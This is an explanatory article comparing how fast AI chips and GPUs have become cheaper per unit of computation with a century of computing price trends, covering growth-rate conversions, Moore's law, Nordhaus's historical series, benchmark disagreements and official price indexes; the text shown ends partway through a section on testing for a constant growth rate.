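# Is AI hardware getting cheaper more slowly than computers did? A century of computing prices compared with GPU and AI accelerator trends

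## What does price-performance measure, and how are its growth rates compared?

Price-performance is the computing performance that a unit of money buys. Analysts often put its doubling time for AI chips at two to three years. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated 2.46 years in 2022 from 470 graphics chips, and judged anything below two years or above three implausible. The price-performance of computers in the 1990s doubled in about one year, according to figures in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* by the economist William Nordhaus (2007). Taken at face value, these figures show AI hardware getting cheaper more slowly than ordinary computers did, but they measure different things in different units, so a comparison has to begin with the definitions.

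### Chips, operations and peak speed

A processor is a chip that carries out a program's instructions. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in laptops and servers, has a modest number of fast cores that can handle almost any task. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. Training or running an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, and Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the parallel design of GPUs suits this work better than a CPU does. The term "AI accelerator" covers both datacenter GPUs and chips designed for AI from the start, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium.

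The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Current AI chips perform hundreds of trillions of FLOP/s or more.

How many depends on the number format, that is, on how many bits represent each number. The 32-bit format (FP32) keeps about seven decimal digits. Some scientific work needs 64 bits, while AI models tolerate 16 or 8, and the newest chips also support 4. Shorter numbers need less memory and less circuitry, so halving the bits usually about doubles the speed. Two further features raise it again:

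- **Tensor cores**, which NVIDIA added to its GPUs in 2017, multiply small matrices in one instruction. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third in a single clock cycle, which amounts to 64 multiplications and 64 additions.
- **Sparsity support**, which followed in 2020, can double the speed when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero.

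Manufacturers list the resulting maximum, called peak performance, on a chip's specification sheet. Real programs do not reach it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AI training reaches 20 to 70 percent of peak, and common supercomputing workloads reach 5 to 20 percent. Studies of GPU prices still use peak performance because it lets them compare chips on a common basis. Readers can easily mistake it for a measured speed. In October 2025, the description of Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) attributed the figures to benchmark tests. By February 2026, Our World in Data had changed this to theoretical peak performance.

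Prices also need to be converted to constant dollars, which remove the effect of general inflation. A chip that still costs $10,000 after other prices have risen is cheaper in constant dollars, so the adjustment raises measured price-performance growth in inflationary years. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the price-performance of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in ordinary dollars.

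### FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar

The usual measure of price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price, in FLOP/s per dollar. FLOP per dollar instead measures the total arithmetic the buyer gets for the money. Calculating it also requires the chip's lifetime and its utilisation rate, which is the average share of peak speed it achieves over that lifetime.

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s ÷ price) × lifetime in seconds × utilisation rate

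For example, Epoch AI puts the 2023 price of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used datacenter GPU, at $30,000. The specification sheet reproduced in the University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, which means about 990 trillion without it. Dividing the lower figure by the price gives 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If the owner runs the chip for five years, or 158 million seconds, at an average of 40 percent of peak, each dollar buys 33 billion × 158 million × 0.4, or about 2.1 × 10^18 operations.

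Sources disagree about the lifetime to use in that calculation. Large cloud companies depreciate their GPUs over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026), which also cites a critic who argues for about three. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, according to a filing quoted by the accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky. Epoch AI assumed two years in its 2023 study. At the same price, an H100 delivers 4.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar with a two-year life and 20 percent utilisation, and 4.4 × 10^18, about ten times as many, with a six-year life and 70 percent utilisation.

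Other authors spread the price over time without fixing a date of retirement. Nordhaus counts a yearly capital cost for each computer, consisting of 10 percent real interest and 10 percent depreciation, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a chip loses value at the rate newer hardware improves. Under its formula, a chip is worth about 72 percent of its purchase price after one year, so the first year of owning a $30,000 H100 costs about $8,300.

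The choice between the two measures often makes little difference to growth rates. If a study assumes the same lifetime and utilisation rate for every chip, converting FLOP/s per dollar to FLOP per dollar multiplies the whole series by a constant, so the growth rate stays the same. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs common in AI research. Its 2023 estimate, in FLOP per dollar, was 2.1 years. The growth rates differ only if lifetimes or utilisation change from one generation of chips to the next. For example, cutting the lifetime from six years to five reduces FLOP per dollar by a sixth but does not affect FLOP/s per dollar.

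Our World in Data leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, and Epoch AI's 2026 prices cover the accelerator card or module but not the server around it, so neither figure measures the full cost of computing.

### Converting one growth rate into another

Let *g* be the annual growth rate of price-performance, so that *g* = 0.5 means 50 percent more performance per dollar each year. The other common units follow from it:

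- natural logarithmic rate: r = ln(1 + g)
- base-10 logarithmic rate, or orders of magnitude per year: b = log10(1 + g) = r ÷ 2.303
- doubling time in years: T = ln(2) ÷ r, or about 0.693 ÷ r

The third formula holds because steady growth at rate *r* multiplies performance per dollar by e^(rt) after *t* years, and that factor reaches 2 when *rt* equals ln(2). The annual growth rate is g = e^r − 1 if the logarithmic rate uses natural logs, or g = 10^b − 1 if it uses base-10 logs.

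Many economists report the fall in the cost of a fixed amount of computing instead of the gain in performance per dollar, and the two percentages differ. If a calculation costs $1 this year and 50 cents next year, its cost has fallen by 50 percent, but performance per dollar has risen by 100 percent because a dollar now buys two calculations instead of one. In general, a fall of *c* corresponds to a gain of *c* ÷ (1 − *c*), so a 75 percent fall is a 300 percent gain. Because a fall in cost can never reach 100 percent while a gain has no upper limit, fast progress looks more modest when it is reported as a fall in cost.

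Natural logarithmic rates avoid this problem, which is one reason Nordhaus uses them. A rate of +0.693 is a doubling and −0.693 is a halving, so a gain and the matching fall differ only in sign.

| Annual growth in performance per dollar | Natural logarithmic rate | Base-10 logarithmic rate | Equivalent annual fall in cost | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.2% | 0.079 | 16.7% | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
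| 30% | 26.2% | 0.114 | 23.1% | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| 40% | 33.6% | 0.146 | 28.6% | 2.1 years | 29-fold |
| 50% | 40.5% | 0.176 | 33.3% | 1.7 years | 58-fold |
| 100% | 69.3% | 0.301 | 50.0% | 1.0 year | 1,024-fold |

If price-performance grows 50 percent a year instead of 30, its doubling time is less than a year shorter, but its gain over a decade is about four times as large.

The main studies report growth rates in different units. Nordhaus's rate for the decade from 1985 is a logarithmic decline in cost of 74.3 percent a year, which is equivalent to performance per dollar growing 110 percent a year and doubling in just over eleven months. Costs therefore fell by about half each year, although a reader who took the 74.3 percent for an ordinary price fall would conclude that they fell by three quarters.

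*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's work to the CPUs of the 2000s and 2010s. Both sources give growth rates in percent, but Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms and Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so their rates have to be multiplied by 2.303 to match his. Their average of 19.5 percent a year for 2000 to 2005 becomes 44.9 percent, about three quarters of Nordhaus's 60.8 percent for 1995 onward. In ordinary annual growth, the two rates are 57 percent and 84 percent. The easiest mistake is to compare 19.5 directly with 60.8, which makes progress appear to have dropped to a third of its former pace. Even the converted rates should be compared with some caution, because Coyle and Hampton price processors while Nordhaus prices whole computers.

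Epoch AI's 2022 study gives growth as doubling times and orders of magnitude per year. Its main result, 0.122 orders of magnitude per year, equals annual growth of about 33 percent, not 12 percent. Epoch AI's 2026 figure of 49 percent is already an annual growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues use doubling times and compound annual growth rates, which are the same as *g*.

Doubling times for performance and for performance per dollar can also differ, because prices change. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP32 speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.67 years, while release prices doubled about every 5.03 years. Subtracting the price growth rate from the performance growth rate gives the growth rate of performance per dollar: 1 ÷ 1.67 − 1 ÷ 5.03 ≈ 0.40 doublings a year. If both trends held for the same chips, performance per dollar would have doubled about every 2.5 years.

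### What Moore's law states

Comparisons of this kind often use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a yardstick. The original version was narrower and had a different rate. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) about the "complexity for minimum component costs", the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but beyond some number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had roughly doubled each year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000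 in 1975. He had drawn the trend through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that complexity had indeed about doubled every year. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20, finer lines a factor of about 32, and better circuit and device design the remaining factor of about 100. Further gains from design would be small because components already filled most of the available surface. He therefore suggested that the doubling time might lengthen to two years by the end of the decade, which is annual growth of 41 percent. Nordhaus attributes an 18-month doubling time to this revision, but that figure does not appear in the 1975 text.

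*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* notes that writers have since extended Moore's law to almost every measure of hardware performance. Epoch AI's 2022 study, for example, treats it as a doubling of FLOP/s every two years for comparison. But transistor count alone does not determine speed. The H100, which has 80 billion transistors, performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second according to NVIDIA's specification page, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on its tensor cores. Clock speed also matters, and until Dennard scaling failed around 2004 to 2006, smaller transistors ran faster at the same power per unit of chip area.

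Performance has sometimes grown faster than Moore's law implies and sometimes slower. Nordhaus finds that computer power outpaced the law by 18 percent a year between 1982 and 2001. Coyle and Hampton find that CPU performance lagged behind it in every period they studied after 1998. Among the AI chips in Epoch AI's 2023 study, transistor counts doubled every 2.89 years and FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years.

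A chip's price is separate from its component count, even in Moore's own forecast. He expected the design with the lowest cost per component to go from 50 components in 1965 to about 1,000 in 1970, while the manufacturing cost of each component fell to a tenth. With twenty times the components, the whole chip would have cost twice as much to make. The selling price can also change while the chip stays the same. Epoch AI's price for the H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which alone raises its performance per dollar by 15 percent before adjusting for inflation.

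## How fast did computing get cheaper between hand calculation and 2006?

Most studies of computer prices begin with the mainframes of the early 1950s. Nordhaus wanted to compare recent progress with earlier progress, so he collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from clerks with pencil and paper to personal computers sold in 2006. He sorted them into seven stages by the technology that did the calculating.

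| Stage | Dates in the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | up to about 1900 | A clerk adding a ledger column |
| Mechanical | about 1623 to 1945 | Burroughs adding machine |
| Electromechanical | 1902 to 1950 | IBM Type 601 |
| Relays (electromagnetic switches) | 1939 to 1944 | Harvard Mark I |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942 to 1961 | ENIAC |
| Transistors | 1956 to 1979 | IBM 360 |
| Microprocessors | 1971 onward | IBM PC |

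The stages overlap, and hand calculation remained normal long after the first calculating machines appeared. Nordhaus counts only about 8,200 calculators produced by 1900, compared with 910,000 by 1920.

### How a clerk and a personal computer fit on one scale

Nordhaus measures speed in computations per second (CPS), an index in which hand calculation equals 1. The name is slightly misleading, because a person who scores 1 takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply two. No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so he uses different measures for different eras and links them.

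For machines up to about 1944, Nordhaus started from addition time because almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add. In a comparison the Burroughs company published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Where a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition.

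A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts these early devices on the same scale as electronic computers. It estimates how much information a machine delivers per second:

computer power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

Memory and word length (the size of the numbers the machine handles) are in bits, and the times are in seconds. The numerator rises with the information in each operation. The denominator is the average time per operation for a program that does seven additions for every multiplication.

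Hand calculation, which must score 1.0 on the index, is a convenient test of the formula. A five-digit number takes 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus assumes that a person working by hand has a memory of 3.32 bits, or one decimal digit. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, the denominator is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8 = 16.1 seconds, and the score is 1.0.

For computers from the war until about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. An earlier version of the study, Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives it in this simplified form:

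computer power ≈ 10^6 × √{[(word length − 7) × memory] ÷ [calculation time + input-output time]}

The 2007 article prints the formula without the square root. Knight based the calculation time on the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, so his formula is closer to real workloads than Moravec's. It also includes the time a computer spends reading input and writing output.

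Another measure of computer speed in the mainframe era was millions of instructions per second (MIPS), which is the clock rate divided by clock cycles per instruction, expressed in millions. It doesn't account for word length or how much work each instruction does. In 2002, Nordhaus compared it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

For the mid-1980s onward, he could use benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. Dhrystone, a short artificial program written in 1984, covers the years to 1990. For 1993 onward, he used tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose 2000 edition included chess, file compression, image recognition and quantum physics.

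The VAX 11-780, a computer from 1978, links the benchmarks to the older measures. Engineers rate it at 1 MIPS by convention, and Nordhaus puts it at about 150 million times hand calculation. A computer that a benchmark rates at 1,000 times the VAX is thus at about 150 billion times hand calculation. To compare his index with floating-point speeds, Nordhaus uses a rough conversion of 475 CPS to one FLOP/s.

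### How a purchase price becomes a cost per computation

Nordhaus spreads his yearly capital charge, 10 percent interest plus 10 percent depreciation, over 7.2 million seconds (2,000 hours) of use and adds operating costs:

cost per million computations = (0.20 × price ÷ 7,200,000 + operating cost per second) ÷ millions of computations per second

The appendix to the 2002 version has enough detail to follow one machine through the calculation. An IBM 704 cost $2 million in 1956, or $9.78 million in 1996 dollars. Twenty percent of that is $1.96 million a year, or about 27 cents for each second of use. The machine performed 94,200 units of work per second, in the larger units of that version, so a million units cost $2.88 in capital. Operating costs raise the total to $3.10. (In the text of that version Nordhaus gives depreciation as 20 percent, but this figure only works out with 10.)

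Operating costs added about 8 percent to the capital cost of the IBM 704, but they made up 63 percent of the total cost of a 2002 Dell computer in the same appendix. This matters when comparing Nordhaus's series with studies of AI chips, which usually count only the purchase price. From the IBM 704 to the Dell, the capital cost per unit of computing fell about 2 percentage points a year faster, in logarithmic terms, than the total cost.

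Assuming a fixed depreciation rate has a similarly small effect. If the true rate had risen from 10 percent for mainframes to 30 percent for personal computers over 40 years, the capital cost of the later machines would double, reducing the annual rate of decline by 1.7 percentage points.

The cost of hand calculation is the worker's wage. At one computation per second, a million computations take 278 hours. Nordhaus puts their cost at $458 in 2006 dollars, which implies pay of about $1.65 an hour. By 2006, a million computations cost about $6 × 10^−11, including operating costs. Using his conversion of 475 computations per second to one FLOP/s, a dollar bought roughly 35 trillion floating-point operations.

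### The gain since 1850 and the break around 1944

Between 1850 and 2006, computing per constant dollar rose about 7.1 trillion-fold. The average logarithmic rate was 19.1 percent a year, equal to annual growth of 21 percent and a doubling time of 3.6 years. Speed alone rose about 2 trillion-fold. Measured against wages instead of general prices, the gain was 73 trillion-fold, because wages rose much more than prices. Nordhaus's conclusion gives 2 trillion for performance in constant dollars, but his main table gives that figure for speed.

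Almost none of this progress came before the Second World War. The median device of 1900 to 1939 was 18 times as fast as a person, but each computation still cost a fifth as much as one done by hand, because users had to pay for the machine as well as an operator. The median device of the 1940s was about 1,700 times as fast as a person, and the median device of 2000 to 2006 was 839 billion times as fast.

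Nordhaus found that a break in the trend at 1944 fits the data best, although the evidence for that year over nearby ones is weak. By then, engineers had begun to replace mechanical parts with relays and vacuum tubes, and John von Neumann set out the principles of the stored-program computer in 1945.

For the years after the break, he fitted a spline, a line made of straight segments that join at fixed dates, to the logarithm of the constant-dollar cost of computing. The spline's slope can change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Each regression coefficient is the change in slope at one date, so the rate for any period is the sum of the coefficients up to that point. For 1955 to 1965, the sum is −0.006 − 0.445 + 0.026 = −0.425, a logarithmic decline of 42.5 percent a year.

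| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost per year | Annual growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time | Gain over ten years | Size of t-statistic for the change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 years | 91-fold | 6.8 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 years | 70-fold | 0.2 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years | 38-fold | 0.6 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 years | 9-fold | 1.9 |
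| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold | 6.3 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 years | 440-fold | 1.2 |

Before 1945 the fitted decline is 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The last column gives the ratio of each change in slope to its standard error. Statisticians usually want a ratio of about 2 before they treat a change as more than chance, and only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 clearly pass. The apparent slowdown after 1995 is 13.5 points with a standard error of 11.4, so it could easily be noise. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline.

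Nordhaus also splits the data at 1980. From 1945 to 1980, the cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 percent a year, so the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew 45 percent a year and doubled every 1.9 years. After 1980, the logarithmic rate was 64 percent, which means 90 percent annual growth and a doubling time of 1.1 years. The "historical rate" of computing can therefore mean a doubling in about one year, about two years, or, if the comparison period is 1975 to 1985, more than three.

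All of these rates are extreme compared with those for other goods. Nordhaus compares computing with electricity. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell about 6 percent a year in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computing fell 47 percent a year in the six decades after the Second World War.

The long-run average growth rate has changed little between versions of the study. The first version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), gives 55 percent a year from 1940, and the 2002 version gives 48 percent. The 2007 version's average since 1945 is 45 percent in logarithmic terms, or 57 percent in ordinary growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) extends the series to 2012 and gives 53 percent a year since 1940. Nordhaus calls this a rate of cost decline, but a 53 percent fall every year for 72 years would put costs far below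 the range of his chart, so the figure is almost certainly growth in performance per dollar.

### How well the series holds up

Small errors in each link of an index that joins several different tests can add up over a trillion-fold change. Nordhaus checked for this directly by having his colleague Ray Fair run 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and 1 trillion additions in 315 seconds on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer. With these times, Moravec's formula rates the machine at 470 billion times hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the linked index.

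The agreement is close, but the check depends on Moravec's formula, in which longer words and larger memory raise the score. The gain in raw arithmetic speed is smaller. The Dell took about 0.3 billionths of a second to do an addition, compared with seven seconds by hand. With seven additions to each multiplication, it was roughly 46 billion times as fast as a person, which is about a tenth of its score on either measure. A factor of ten spread over six decades is about 4 percentage points a year in logarithmic terms, so the choice of formula affects the total much more than it affects the growth rates.

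The comparison between hand calculation and electronic computers is also imprecise. In 2002 Nordhaus rated a Dell with the same clock speed at 75 billion times hand calculation, less than a fifth of the 2007 figure. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that the cost axis of the main chart in the 2001 version appears to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. A constant error of that kind does not affect growth rates.

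#### Benchmarks and tasks

Disagreement among benchmarks is more serious because it does affect growth rates. Nordhaus and his research assistant Eric Weese made three comparisons:

- **Thirty computers tested between December 1998 and November 1999.** Performance per constant dollar rose at a logarithmic rate of 38 percent a year on SYSmark98, a test of office programs, and 24 percent on WorldBench, a test by the magazine *PC World*. The publishers could not explain the difference. With standard errors of about 20 points, though, the two rates are statistically compatible.
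- **Seven computers from 1995 and 1996.** SPEC and WorldBench gave almost identical rates, 67 and 66 percent.
- **Computers sold from 1992 to 2002.** WorldBench showed 52 percent a year and Nordhaus's own index 62 percent, with standard errors of only 2 and 3 points.

The third comparison is the most informative because it covers a decade and the gap is well outside the margin of error. Expressed as ordinary annual growth, the rates are 68 and 86 percent, with doubling times of 1.3 and 1.1 years. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. Everyday software seems to have gained less from new computers in the 1990s than Nordhaus's index implies, although the two samples contained different machines.

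None of the benchmarks weights tasks by economic importance. SPEC gives a quantum physics simulation the same weight as a word processor, although few households run physics simulations. Nordhaus argues that the changing mix of tasks, if anything, makes his index understate progress. An index based only on addition would have fallen at nearly the same rate, and one based on modern tasks would have fallen faster because those tasks were impossible a century ago. In the 2002 version, he was less sure that this held for the 1990s, when the benchmarks diverged.

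The software researcher Derek Jones raises a different objection in Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* He notes that cost per operation reflects the processor and memory but leaves out data storage and input-output, which account for most of the cost of some systems. This objection applies less to the machines that Nordhaus rated with Knight's formula, which includes input-output time, than to machines rated with the later benchmarks. For a comparison with AI chips, however, a narrow measure of arithmetic is closer to what the chip studies use.

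#### The years before 1945

Nordhaus says his estimates for this period are subject to large errors. He and Weese found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

Even the ranking of devices is uncertain. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. Nordhaus infers that an abacus champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person calculating by hand. A user with the lowest Japanese abacus licence was only about 10 percent faster than hand calculation.

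Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, puts the gain in speed over manual methods from 1900 to 1940 at a thousandfold, whereas Nordhaus estimates perhaps a tenfold gain from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. The disagreement affects the size of the break in 1944 but hardly changes the rates after it. If the estimated cost of computing in 1945 were wrong by a factor of three, the average rate of decline from then to 2006 would change by less than 2 percentage points a year.

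#### The slow 1970s

Nordhaus could not explain the slow spell in the middle of his series, and he left its timing open. The timing depends partly on where the segments of the fitted line join. In the 2007 regression, the segments join at mid-decade, and growth is 44 percent a year from 1965 to 1975 and 24 percent from 1975 to 1985. In the 2002 version, they join at the start of each decade, and the slow period runs from 1960 to 1980, with growth of about 30 percent a year in both decades.

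AI Impacts reports that a 2008 study of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found a slowdown, with MIPS per dollar growing more slowly in the 1970s and 1980s. This is only weak confirmation, because their figures come from a dataset by John McCallum that Nordhaus also used. By contrast, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes a steady doubling every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s.

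*Performance Measures for Computers*, by the economist Jack Triplett, reproduces an official price index for mainframes from 1953 to 2000, which provides a more independent check. In current dollars, the index fell less than 9 percent a year from 1967 to 1976, then by a total of 60 percent over the next two years. Inflation was high in the 1970s, so the real decline was faster, but the pattern suggests that computing did improve more slowly for part of that period and that the slow years came earlier than 1975 to 1985.

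### Why official computer prices fell more slowly

Government statisticians had tracked computer prices for decades before Nordhaus published, and their indexes fell far more slowly than his. He compares his results with series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and with two academic studies of personal computers, one by Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport and the other by Paul Chwelos.

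| Price series | Period | Real price decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| BEA, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 17.8% |
| BEA, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| BLS, workstations and personal computers | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| BLS, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% |
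| Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37.2% |
| Nordhaus, computing power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Nordhaus, computing power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

Part of the gap may come from units, because Nordhaus's rates are logarithmic while several of the others look like ordinary yearly falls. For the BEA series from 1969, he gives 18.7 percent in the table but 23 percent in the text, and these figures agree if the first is an ordinary fall in price and the second is growth in performance per dollar. Converted to ordinary falls, his two rates are 40 and 44 percent, which is fairly close to the academic studies but still more than twice the rate for computers and peripherals.

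The official series are quality-adjusted (hedonic) indexes. To build one, statisticians estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a computer, such as memory or disk size, and subtract the value of any improvement from the change in price. Triplett explains the method with an invented example. A UNIVAC costs $400,000 and a new computer with 1.5 times its performance costs $600,000, so the cost per unit of performance has not changed. But if 50 percent more performance adds only 35 percent to market prices, the quality-adjusted price has risen 11 percent ($600,000 ÷ ($400,000 × 1.35) = 1.11).

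If the new computer has 1.8 times the performance instead, cost per unit of performance falls 17 percent, but the hedonic index falls only 4 percent. Whenever the price buyers pay rises less than proportionally with performance, a hedonic index falls more slowly than a simple cost per computation, even if both use the same data.

Nordhaus offers two other explanations, that official indexes rely on the prices of components and features, and that at the time they contained no direct measure of performance. An earlier BLS regression for desktop computers included clock speed, memory, and features such as speakers and a fax modem, but no benchmark score. The lack of performance measures cannot fully explain the difference, because Chwelos used them and still found a slower decline than Nordhaus.

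The second explanation, which Nordhaus considers more important, is that a computer's price covers much besides computation. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk drives, ports, software, case and assembly, whose prices probably fell more slowly than the price of computing. If a quarter of a computer's value fell 50 percent a year and the rest fell 10 percent, an index of the whole machine would fall about 20 percent.

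The same point implies that Nordhaus's series understates the progress of processors, because he divides the price of the whole computer by its speed. He estimates the effect by assuming that computation made up all of a computer in 1965 but only a quarter of one in 2005. Excluding the other parts raises the rate at which the price of computing fell over those 40 years from 45 to 48 percent a year.

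The BLS index for semiconductors, which covers chips alone, supports this explanation. It fell 50.5 percent a year, which is in the same range as Nordhaus's rates and much faster than the official figures for whole computers.

The official indexes also differ from Nordhaus's estimates on when progress was fastest. In Triplett's figures, which are in current dollars, personal computer prices fell 15.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1995 and 32.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Mainframe prices also fell faster in the second period, by 26.5 percent a year compared with 12.5 percent in the first. In Nordhaus's estimates, progress was fastest from 1985 to 1995 and slightly slower afterward.

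Over several decades these differences become very large. Jones cites an index by the economist Robert Gordon in which the quality-adjusted price of mainframes fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983. Adjusted for inflation using Nordhaus's appendix, the fall is about 3,400-fold. Nordhaus's fitted rates for the same years compound to a fall of about 90,000-fold. These declines are equivalent to computing per constant dollar growing by about 29 and 43 percent a year, respectively.

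## Did computing's rate of improvement itself rise over the century?

Nordhaus's growth rates for individual periods after 1945 range from 24 to 110 percent a year. The long-run average is a fair standard for AI chips if the rate fluctuated around a constant, but if the rate was rising, the average understates the pace computing had reached by 2000. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Santa Fe Institute studied whether it was rising, using a dataset of record-setting machines that starts in the 19th century.

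### Records across technologies

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT published the dataset in 2006. They track progress in a function that devices perform, whereas most studies of technical progress follow one kind of device, such as disk drives or jet engines. They divide information technology into storing, transporting and transforming information, where transforming means calculating. Their single series for calculation includes mechanical calculators, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers and machines with integrated circuits, from personal computers to supercomputers.

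A machine enters the series only if it beats every earlier machine in the database, so the trend runs along the upper edge of the data. The researchers need reliable figures only for the best machines of each period, but one overrated machine can keep later machines that set genuine records out of the series. The Santa Fe group later dropped a 2001 AlphaServer supercomputer after Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong.

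Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, restate the 2006 results beside new ones for energy technology:

| Measure | Period | Progress per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information stored per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% ± 1.6 | 3.3 years |
| Information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% ± 3.1 | 2.6 years |
| Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9% ± 2.7 | 3.7 years |
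| Bandwidth per dollar and length of cable | 1850–2004 | 19.1% ± 2.8 | 3.6 years |
| Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% ± 2.7 | 1.9 years |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% ± 2.5 | 2.2 years |

The doubling times assume that these are natural logarithmic rates, because *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) defines the rate of progress as the exponent of an exponential curve. A logarithmic rate of 30.9 percent means that calculations per second per constant dollar grew 36 percent a year. If 30.9 percent were already the ordinary annual growth rate, the doubling time would be 2.6 years. Raw speed grew faster than speed per dollar, probably because the fastest machines of 2004 were supercomputers that cost far more than a calculator of the 1890s.

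#### Why a single device can mislead

A function can improve at a very different rate from one device that performs it. Individual technologies often improve quickly and then level off, while a newer technology takes over and keeps the function improving. In Koh and Magee's energy data, ropes, belts and shafts became only 0.7 percent a year better at carrying power over a distance, while electrical transmission improved 13.2 percent a year. High-voltage direct current continued the electrical trend when alternating current levelled off.

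One type of device can also improve faster than the best available technology for the same task. The energy that capacitors store per litre grew 21.5 percent a year, compared with 3.7 percent for batteries. But the best capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much per litre as the best batteries, so their progress did not raise the most energy that any device could store per litre. A trend fitted to GPUs alone could likewise overstate how fast computing as a whole improved.

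Magee gives the example of a logistic curve, which rises and then flattens, fitted to Moore's original data. It puts the ceiling below 10,000 components per chip, but chips had about a billion by 2008. He also points out that the record series for calculation had risen by seven orders of magnitude before Moore made his forecast. The industry's later efforts to keep up with Moore's law therefore cannot explain how the trend began, though they may have helped sustain it.

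### Testing for a constant rate

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate. The lines for calculation explain about 95 percent of the variation. This is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it seems, because a straight line would also closely fit a gently bending curve that spans more than ten orders of magnitude.

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales examined the same six series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They found two faults in the straight-line regressions: the trends bent, and errors close together in time resembled each other. They replaced the exponential with a more flexible power function:

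y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

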